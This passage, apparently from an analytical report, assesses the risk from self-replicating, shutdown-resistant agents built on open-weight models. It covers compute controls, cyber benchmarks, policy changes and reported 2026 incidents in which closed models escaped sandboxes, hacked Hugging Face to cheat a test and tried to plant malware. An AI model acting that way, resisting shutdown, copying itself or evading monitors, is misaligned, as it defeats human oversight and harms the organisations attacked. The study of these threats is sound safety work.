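Even a population that tends to grow can easily die out while it is small. Suppose each copy independently has a 25% chance of producing another each day and a 20% chance of being removed. A population that starts with one agent would die out about 75% of the time, because the first few copies may all be removed before they multiply. Starting with ten agents reduces the risk to about 6%. The paper's condition is therefore necessary for lasting growth but not sufficient, especially when someone launches only one agent.

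The copying rate depends on the agent's profits, because each new copy costs money to set up. If setting up a copy costs an assumed $100, the agent with $4.57 a day left over needs 22 days to save for one. Its population can grow by at most about 4.6% a day, and will shrink if copies last less than about three weeks on average. Copying at 20% a day would require each copy to make a profit of $20 a day. The copies would also compete for the same work, so profits would probably fall as the population grew.

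The maker could slow copying further by taking part of the agents' surplus. Taking half would halve the money available for new copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an arrangement in which each copy keeps its own wallet but sends part of its surplus to the maker, and predicts that such arrangements will appear earlier than fully independent agents.

In practice, neither rate would stay constant. Copies of the same agent behave alike, so defenders who learn to recognise one may be able to remove many at once. But the copies that survive a search are likely to be better hidden, so the next search may find fewer. According to the paper, a level 4 agent would probably improve its odds by changing tactics after each loss.

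There is little evidence about which effect would be stronger. All thirteen of Spore.fun's descendants stopped within five months, but mostly because their coins failed, not because anyone was hunting them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them highly robust.

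### Is computing power the easiest thing to block?

Every copy of an agent needs a computer to run on, so governments could try to stop rogue agents by controlling who can buy or rent computers. AI safety researchers have argued online about how well this would work.

Those who think rogue agents could be denied processors accept that online crime is hard to prevent, so agents may well get money. They consider sales of powerful processors much easier to control, because these are physical goods that relatively few companies make and rent out. A large population of agents would also be easier to notice than a small one. And a world able to agree on a major slowdown in AI development could presumably also agree to keep processors away from rogue agents.

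Their opponents reply that an enormous number of processors, including gaming cards and data-centre chips, are already in private hands and that nobody tracks them. Sellers and hosting companies often ask few questions. One participant said they had rented three machines with eight H100 processors each the previous week, without any identity check. Agents could also pay people to buy hardware for them. Even if the United States and its allies confiscated gaming cards on a large scale, which is hard to imagine, other countries might still allow sales to attract business.

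The opponents also doubt that police could find every machine. The agents could split into many small, independent groups, and governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgencies organised this way.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sceptics of blocking claim only that agents of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate completely. They think governments could keep such agents from getting most of the world's processors, and do not expect the agents to get even 5%. They expect the agents' position to worsen as newer chips come under tighter control. Blocking could therefore keep the population small even if it could not remove every copy. *Self-Sovereign Agent* reaches a similar conclusion about control by cloud companies and governments, which it says "affects prevalence, not existence".

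How well blocking works also depends on the model's size. One participant imagined a future model whose weights took up five terabytes even after compression. It would need eight to twelve machines with eight H100s each, though an ordinary data-centre connection between them might be fast enough. Another calculated that such a connection would be borderline for a model with ten terabytes of weights. That model would probably run on 20 machines, but it would use only about a fifth to a quarter of the processors' capacity. Rules on renting large groups of machines would therefore seriously hinder an agent running the most powerful models, but not one running Qwen3.6-27B, which needs one processor.

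An agent could also run on cheap, ordinary servers if it copied only its harness and paid a company to run the model, but that company could then cut off every copy it recognised.

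## How capable must such an agent be to do serious harm?

How much damage an agent could do depends mostly on its model's abilities. Even an agent that is impossible to switch off can be almost harmless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) grades AI risks as local, catastrophic or existential. A catastrophe affects about a tenth of the world's population, and an existential disaster is one from which humanity never recovers. Because an insulting blog post and a wave of ransomware would both count as local, the scale below divides the lower end more finely. It also accounts for how hard the agent is to remove.

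| Level | What the agent must be able to do | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nuisance | Write, use websites and work unsupervised for hours or days | Time horizons on software tasks |
| 2. Persistent criminal operation | Break into weakly defended networks and make money from it | Simulated attack on a weakly defended company |
| 3. Population too costly to remove | Break into well-defended networks, avoid detection and replace lost copies | Simulated attack on a hardened company, plus tests of self-replication |
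| 4. Mass casualties or takeover | Get a weapon made and used, or defeat governments' attempts to regain control | Developers' biological thresholds for the weapon, nothing comparable for takeover |

An agent might reach a higher level without having all the abilities in the lower ones. For example, it might be able to help someone make a pathogen, which belongs at level 4, but be unable to keep itself running for a week on rented servers.

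### Level 1: a nuisance

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in February 2026, was at this level. The nearest test is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer rank the best models.

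Models much weaker than those needed for serious harm can already be a nuisance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. It cited outside data that placed open models four to eight months behind closed ones, so open models have probably passed this level too.

An agent can keep running for longer than its time horizon, because even over weeks it mostly does short tasks, and it can fail at many of them and carry on.

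### Level 2: a persistent criminal operation

A criminal agent has to break into other people's computers. In *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks. The best closed models of February 2026 had a horizon of about three hours when they could use two million tokens per task. Raising the limit to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An agent that can spend more money on computing is therefore a better hacker, even with the same model. Open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The horizon had been doubling in about that time, so open models probably had a horizon about half as long.

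Solving separate tasks doesn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025, but a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network.

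In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among open models, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, averaged 11.

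One success in ten may be enough for a criminal if attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Assuming Kimi K3 costs the same, a successful attack would cost about $460 on average. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, defenders might remove the agent after its first failed attempt that set off an alarm.

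The simulation also ends with the break-in. A criminal operation must then turn the stolen access into money and keep the money, which is a separate and in some ways harder problem. Kimi K3's result is good evidence that an open model can sometimes hack a small, badly protected company, but not that it could run a criminal operation.

### Level 3: a population too costly to remove

At this level, defenders could in principle remove every copy but would have to spend more than they are willing to. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) compares AI systems released without controls to invasive species such as cane toads and kudzu, which are extremely difficult to eradicate once established. The comparison concerns AI that matches human experts at most things. A less capable population might also survive if it could replace the copies it lost, but it would need more than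 the badly maintained machines that computer worms usually infect.

The nearest test is Zero Energy, a harder simulation that took AISI five months to build. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on its machines, a dedicated workstation for its administrator and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two models, both closed OpenAI models, solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

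Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons to be cautious about the results. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers that should have been harder to get to. Most importantly, no security team was watching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable team. Agents would need that ability to survive while people were trying to find them and shut them down.

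The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the first attempt at Zero Energy succeeded, so the test also almost immediately stopped being useful for ranking the strongest models. AISI describes the result as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from July, failed every time, and in the autumn the best open models were still worse than it at hacking, so an open model would probably have failed too.

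OpenAI puts both Astra models at the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. In the framework's 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the open model gpt-oss to simulate the worst case, and it remained below High, the level under Critical.

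### Level 4: mass casualties or takeover

The most discussed route to mass casualties is an engineered pathogen. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models already outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions about chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. These tests measure advice, but a rogue agent would also have to obtain materials and get a person or an automated laboratory to do the work.

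Developers' thresholds partly reflect this difference. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model High in biology if it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It rates a model Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or if it could complete the whole process without a person. The last condition is the closest to a rogue agent. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed its own threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's worst-case version of its open model gpt-oss stayed below High in biology, but that 2025 result is a poor guide to the open models released since.

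No existing test comes close to measuring whether an agent could take over. The agent would have to carry out a plan for months while governments tried to stop it with the help of their own AI systems. Time-horizon tests and simulated break-ins measure some of the skills involved. Nobody knows how much more a takeover would require, so doing well on these tests doesn't show that a model is close to being capable of one.

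### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on hacking at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The hacking lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

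CAISI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* provide other estimates. *Open-weight models* includes a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

| Ability | Open models tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Single hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
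| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Several | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The true lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. It also notes that tests could overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

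An open-weight model's lag in one ability is a poor guide to its lag in another. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking. Kimi K3, by contrast, rivalled the best American models on general tests but scored 32% to their 76% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models gained the ability to run their own code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

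The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. A US official has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on those outputs would learn programming but little about hacking. The accusation is unproven. If it is true, abilities that closed developers block, including dangerous biology, might spread more slowly than others.

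But such a gap can close fast. GLM-5.3 came out in August, two months after GLM-5.2, and scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai, the developer, kept the same base model and added more training, which it says was not aimed specifically at hacking. The figures are Z.ai's own, and it acknowledges that the model is better at finding flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

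A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved the Zero Energy test, while GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, solved it in all 11 completed runs. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps that closed models made in April, and that it supports no conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

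### Checking a projection

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind on hacking, one of them should have completed it between August and November.

Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack slightly early. AISI and CAISI published its one success on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights afterwards, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. By this measure, the lag was between three and four months.

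One success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. A model that completes the attack only 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. AISI based its estimate on the average number of steps a model completed, not on the first complete attack. A lucky run can make the first success come earlier even if the typical run hasn't improved much.

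On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular also saw the model succeed at some multistage attacks, though it broke instructions in other tests.

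If the same lag applies to Zero Energy, an open model would solve it between April and July 2027. Haigh also expects open models to reach this level in 2027. Both forecasts assume that companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety checks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer with a more dangerous model might never release its weights.

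### Does the absolute level matter, or the gap to defenders?

An agent built on an open-weight model will usually face defenders with better models. Some people conclude that it will never be very dangerous, however capable it becomes, because the defenders will be more capable still. Others think that certain abilities are dangerous no matter who has them.

The case for looking at the gap is strongest in software. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important programs. Once everyone has installed the repairs, an open model that reaches the same level can't use those flaws. For this reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also reports Hugging Face head Clem Delangue's view that a system that stops one attack can stop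 millions more.

Forecasters have had a similar argument about far more capable systems. One of them expects, though not confidently, that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, governments will have much stronger AI systems that can detect the plot or limit the damage. A critic asked how a model that would be terrifying if it escaped from a laboratory in 2027 could be barely worth mentioning in 2028, when anyone could download an equally capable one. The forecaster's answer works only if governments are using the stronger systems by then, and a year is a short time to put them in place.

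Many defenders adapt more slowly than attackers. In the same Next Web article, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, replies to Delangue that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week. An agent looking for money or computers can also choose its victims, so it doesn't have to beat the best-defended company. Haigh thinks the newest models could probably break into some British organisations unaided. He notes that such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody reacts in time.

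Security fixes can even help attackers before they reach users, because a fix shows where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A weaker model may therefore exploit a flaw that a defender's better model found.

AI Frontiers makes a different argument that the absolute level of capability matters. The United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists, so an AI with similar expertise adds less to their security than to the abilities of a terrorist group that has no such experts. Better software also can't prevent every harm, since a virus can spread faster than people can make a vaccine.

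The gap therefore matters most at levels 2 and 3, where defenders can repair software and remove copies. The relevant gap at those levels is between the agent's capability and the defenses of the machines it can reach, many of which belong to people who have never used a leading model. When the threat is a pathogen, the agent's absolute capability matters more, because an agent that could get one made and released would be dangerous even if every government had a better model.

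## How much do these agents add to the risk beyond ordinary misuse?

An agent that resists shutdown adds only the harm it does after its maker would have stopped it. In most crimes that people commit with AI, that is a small part of the total harm. It could be the largest part if the agent copied itself faster than people removed the copies, but no agent built on an open model is publicly known to have done this outside a laboratory. The agents that came closest in 2026 ran on closed models, and nobody had meant to release them.

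### One maker, two agents

Suppose a man downloads an open model and builds two otherwise identical agents, with the same tools, accounts and money. One stops when he tells it to. The other ignores him, and he has destroyed the server's password, so he can't kill the process either. The two do the same damage until the day he wants to stop. The resistant agent's added damage is whatever it does from that day on, minus whatever damage it fails to do because he can't correct it.

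The maker of an agent that sends fake invoices would probably stop it when banks began blocking the payments or the police started investigating. He could then wait and start again with a different story. If the agent resists shutdown, it keeps sending the old invoices to companies that have learned to recognise them, so it finds fewer victims each week while producing new evidence against him. He also loses the money if he has given up the key to the agent's wallet.

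An agent that works without instructions has a clearer advantage in breaking into networks. Air and colleagues suggest that state-backed groups and criminals might use AI worms to evade sanctions, gather intelligence, or keep their access to a network while defenders try to remove them. Defenders can often cut an attacker's connection to compromised machines, but an independent agent could keep working without it. The agent wouldn't need to be disobedient to do this, since it could still follow orders whenever contact resumed. A disobedient agent would hurt a ransomware gang's business, because victims pay in the expectation that the attack will end.

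Stopping an agent also does not recover data it has already stolen. Furze, in *Rogue AI*, mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to "a swarm of open-source agents". If that is accurate, once the agents had copied the records, it made no difference whether they would have obeyed an order to stop.

Someone who wants help making a weapon mostly needs advice, and he keeps the advice whether or not the agent stops when told to. Resistance to shutdown would matter if he lost his nerve before using the weapon, because an agent with money might keep looking for an accomplice or a laboratory instead of dropping the project. This is improbable, since the agent would have to pursue the attack without him and find someone else to do the physical work, but the potential harm is very great. An attacker who used a resistant agent would also give up control over the time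 and target.

Resistance to shutdown matters most when someone has told an agent to earn money and copy itself. The maker could halt all the copies with one order if they were obedient, so police who caught the maker would have a way to stop them. If the copies ignore that order, defenders have to find each one.

The maker's off switch would prevent much more harm if the number of running copies is growing than if it is shrinking. Suppose the maker would have stopped 100 copies after 30 days, and harm is proportional to the total time the copies spend running. If their number grows by 5% a day, about 96% of the harm over 90 days comes after day 30. If it shrinks by 5% a day, only about 21% does.

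### The added risk as a product

The added risk in a given year is roughly:

Added risk = P(launch) × P(survival) × H

P(launch) is the chance that someone launches a resistant agent. P(survival) is the chance that the agent is still running when its maker would have stopped it. H is the average harm it does from then until somebody else stops it. The figures in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how the product of these three terms changes.

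| Assumed case | P(launch) | P(survival) | H | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Launch is certain | 100% | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Survival is certain | 50% | 100% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Agent does far more harm | 50% | 10% | $1 billion | $50 million |

Launch and survival are probabilities, so neither can rise above 100%. From this starting point, making a launch certain doubles the risk, and making survival certain multiplies it by ten. Harm has no such ceiling, or at least a very distant one, so it has by far the most room to change the result. (If many people launched agents, the expected number of launches would replace the chance of one. A hundred launches a year would raise the starting figure to $10 million.)

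Suppose 1,000 other people use the same model for ordinary crime and do $100,000 of damage each, or $100 million in total. The resistant agent at the starting point adds 0.05% to that total, and the agent in the last row adds 50%.

In practice, a more capable model is both more likely to survive and able to do more damage if it does. Survival alone adds little to the risk. For example, Spore.fun's original agent ran for almost five months but spent most of that time replying to people on X.

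The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges open-weight releases by their marginal risk and treats loss of control separately, as a malfunction. Open-weight agents modified to resist shutdown raise both issues. Deliberate human action makes it more likely that such an agent will be launched and survive, but the harm it causes still depends mainly on the model's capability.

### Why the addition may be small

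Most criminals have good reasons to keep control of their tools. Even a person who wants an agent to run indefinitely can use an obedient one and not stop it. The agent MJ Rathbun kept running for six days after its attack on a matplotlib maintainer because its operator left it on, not because it resisted shutdown. Resistance to shutdown makes a difference only if someone the agent would otherwise obey tells it to stop.

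An agent's refusal to shut down makes little difference to anyone other than its owner. The company hosting it can turn off the machine either way, and a victim's request to stop would probably fail even if the agent hadn't been modified to resist shutdown.

Air and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have also removed replication from the thresholds that trigger safeguards under their safety policies. The companies' own documents confirm this, but the reasons they give do not amount to a finding that the risk is small.

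### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into tracked categories, which require safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, and research categories, which OpenAI studies in case they need tracking later. An earlier version tracked "Model Autonomy". In April 2025 OpenAI split this into three abilities and kept only AI self-improvement as a tracked category. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, as did the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction.

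OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition applies whether the model acts on its own initiative or on explicit instructions, so it covers an agent that someone launches with instructions to resist shutdown.

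OpenAI makes an ability a tracked category only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, testers must be able to measure it, and the harm must be severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI does not assess replication against each condition. It says only that the threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature" and that replication could qualify in the future.

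The definition also leaves out harm that relies on abilities in the tracked categories. An agent that survived by breaking into well-defended networks would still trigger safeguards under the cybersecurity category. The change therefore matters mainly for agents that would survive by other means, such as fraud and rented servers. In the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi strongly disliked the change, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly and citing RepliBench, published the same week, as evidence that models were already close to replicating on their own.

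Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and prepare safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. The policy still warns of systems that earn money and spend it on running copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations".

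Anthropic briefly explained the change in the changelog of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that it had given no explanation. The company had set the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and it now believed that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not need ASL-3 safeguards. That judgement concerns fairly weak abilities and leaves open what stronger ones would require.

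By the next major revision, replication no longer had its own threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. The sabotage threshold comes closest to covering these agents, but it concerns AI systems that, unlike an agent on a rented server, have access to sensitive assets and are heavily relied on, for instance inside an AI company.

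These policies are all a poor guide to the risk from open models because they govern what each company does with its own models, most of which run on machines it can switch off. They do not bind Moonshot AI or Z.ai. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what many developers do, and gives this as a reason for no longer promising to take every measure alone. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, including tests on fine-tuned versions. But that assessment doesn't have to set a limit on replication as long as replication is only a research category.

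OpenAI may still change its mind. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control as a risk and defines it partly as being unable to reliably shut down a model. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said there was a strong sense of urgency about also preparing for similar developments outside OpenAI.

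### Why the addition may be large

The threat of prison may discourage someone from launching an agent, but no penalty will change what the agent does once it is running. The police can still offer the maker of an obedient agent a lighter sentence for switching it off, but that offer is useless if the agent resists shutdown and its maker cannot stop it.

A resistant agent also keeps its maker from stopping it if he changes his mind, which matters most when he meant little harm. A mass murderer would never have shut the agent down, so its resistance adds only the harm it does after he is arrested or dies. MJ Rathbun's operator apparently did shut the agent down once its victim asked. If the agent had been able to ignore its operator, it could have carried out many more attacks. Judging by the cases so far, curious people are more likely than murderers to launch an agent and leave it alone,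 so resistance to shutdown may most often do damage by keeping a maker from stopping an agent he no longer wants running.

Keeping such an agent running is also cheap. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a processor for Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful open model in their hacking and copying test, costs $1 to $2 an hour. A maker could prepay a full year for about $9,000 to $18,000. Renting for Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour. Both smaller models that copied themselves could fit on a high-end home graphics card, so some copies might not need a hosting company.

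Copies can also differ from one another. The agents in that experiment used several methods to transfer the model and configured each new copy differently. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the old machine, though nobody had suggested this. Defenders who learned to recognise one copy might therefore miss the next.

The weights stayed the same, so this is far from evolution. But if an agent can edit its own instructions and pass the edits on, copies that ignore requests to stop will outlast those that obey, and the population may become more resistant to shutdown without anyone training it to. Palisade's longest chain across real machines had three new copies, which is too few to show whether this would happen.

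Air and colleagues think it is easier for someone to launch such an agent deliberately than for one of the most advanced models to escape. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of the company that runs it, or recreate them, and might then need far more hardware than an ordinary server has. This is a good argument about how easily an agent could persist, but being easier to launch doesn't make an agent more capable.

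### When developers lost track of their own agents

*When AI goes rogue* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a cybersecurity test, though nobody had instructed them to hack another company. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through flaws that OpenAI's staff had not noticed and moved around the internet undetected for days. Anthropic then reviewed its records and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to Furze, three of the world's largest AI laboratories made such admissions within a fortnight.

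According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, also found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took sustained, potentially harmful action against real people and organisations during its tests. The models tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. OpenAI disclosed another hacking incident around the same time.

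Commentators disagree about how to describe the Hugging Face break-in. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls it the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels, but he also discusses an article that denies the models went "rogue". Newport blames the companies, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give such an agent hacking tools and let it run for days without watching it.

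Newport's criticism seems fair, but negligence is not a reassuring explanation, because it means an agent can get out of control when nobody wants it to. Careless people are surely more common than people who would build an uncontrollable agent on purpose. He is also right that much of the problem lay in supervision. These accounts describe agents that kept going because nobody knew there was anything to stop, rather than agents that refused an order to stop.

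The incidents are also hard to classify under existing warning schemes. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed six warning levels for loss of control, numbered 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 there may be isolated incidents in systems that people are using. The break-ins began in tests, so the scheme's wording might put them at level 1, even though they affected real organisations.

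OpenAI could at least restrict and monitor its own agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, isolated more of its systems, and built monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, one layer of the monitoring checks a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and can pass the case to a person.

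OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. The people who built the system already knew what had gone wrong in July, so a real incident in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

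OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company now also has a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects do not each need their own way to shut a model down. It should work even on a model that resists stopping, as long as the model has not copied itself elsewhere or gained access to the controls.

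### Where the larger risk lies

At the end of 2026, the best closed models pose a larger risk of uncontrolled action than open models modified to resist shutdown. Closed agents have already escaped several times without anyone planning it, and they can do more damage per hour than any agent built on an open model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* puts Astra at the Critical level for hacking, which no open model is known to have reached. Closed agents' limited ability to survive is the main check on this risk, because one company controls the machines they run on and can turn them off once it notices a problem.

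Nobody monitors an open-weight agent that has been modified to resist shutdown, and no company can switch off every copy. This gives the agent more time to act, but current open models would probably be too weak to do much with that time. Ordinary misuse of the same models is a larger problem for now, because it doesn't require an agent that can survive by itself and many more people have a motive for it.

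This ranking could change quickly if open models keep improving. If they stay four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, then by about February 2027 they should match the models that broke into Hugging Face. Someone could then give one hacking tools, leave it running at home for a few days, and cause the same kind of accident with no monitoring system or Control Room in place. The agent might well stop as soon as its owner asked, but the owner would first have to find out that it had escaped.

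## Who could stop such an agent, and whom does the law hold responsible?

No single company or government agency could be sure of stopping an agent that runs on an open model and has copies in several places. Several of them together could probably stop it if they found every copy. The law is less prepared, because it places most duties on large AI companies, which cannot control a copy that someone else has downloaded and altered.

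### What each party can cut off

The table shows what each party could do once it knew which machine, account or wallet belonged to the agent. The speeds are rough judgements.

| Party | What it can cut off | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | The rented machine | Minutes | Backups and copies on other hosts |
| Stablecoin issuer | The tokens it issued | Hours to days | Bitcoin and other money without an issuer |
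| Exchange or payment company | The route into ordinary money | Hours to days | Direct payments in cryptocurrency |
| Model hub | New downloads of the derivative | Hours to days | Every copy already downloaded |
| TEE maker | Proof that the sealed area is genuine | Days to months | The running program |
| Network defender | Access to the defender's own network | Minutes | Machines on other networks |
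| Police | Servers within their reach, and the launcher's freedom | Days to months | Copies abroad |

Hosts have the most direct power to stop such an agent, but they first have to discover that they are hosting it. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a company that rents out thousands of machines knows much less about what runs on them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests watching for unusual patterns of automated renting and requiring some customers to prove that a person is involved. But ordinary businesses also rent servers automatically, so a host that blocked everything suspicious would lose legitimate customers.

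Freezing money works less well than the issuers' powers suggest. In February 2025, hackers stole more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and much of the industry helped search for the money. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% had been frozen. Those thieves were unusually skilled, but an agent with a few thousand dollars would attract far less attention.

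A model hub can slow an agent's spread a little by removing the model. Copies that download their weights from the hub, as some did in Palisade's experiment, would then have to find another source or transfer the large files themselves.

The maker of a TEE can revoke the certificate a processor uses to prove that its sealed area is genuine. Services that require this proof would then withhold the agent's keys, which could prevent a new copy from starting. A copy that already had its keys would keep running. The maker also can't see which programs its processors run, so someone else would have to identify the machine running the agent.

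Police can sometimes remove a program through the servers that control it. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers, and used them to distribute an update that in April uninstalled the program. This worked because the infected machines accepted updates from those servers. If an agent accepted no outside commands, police would have to find each copy separately.

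### How long copies can survive

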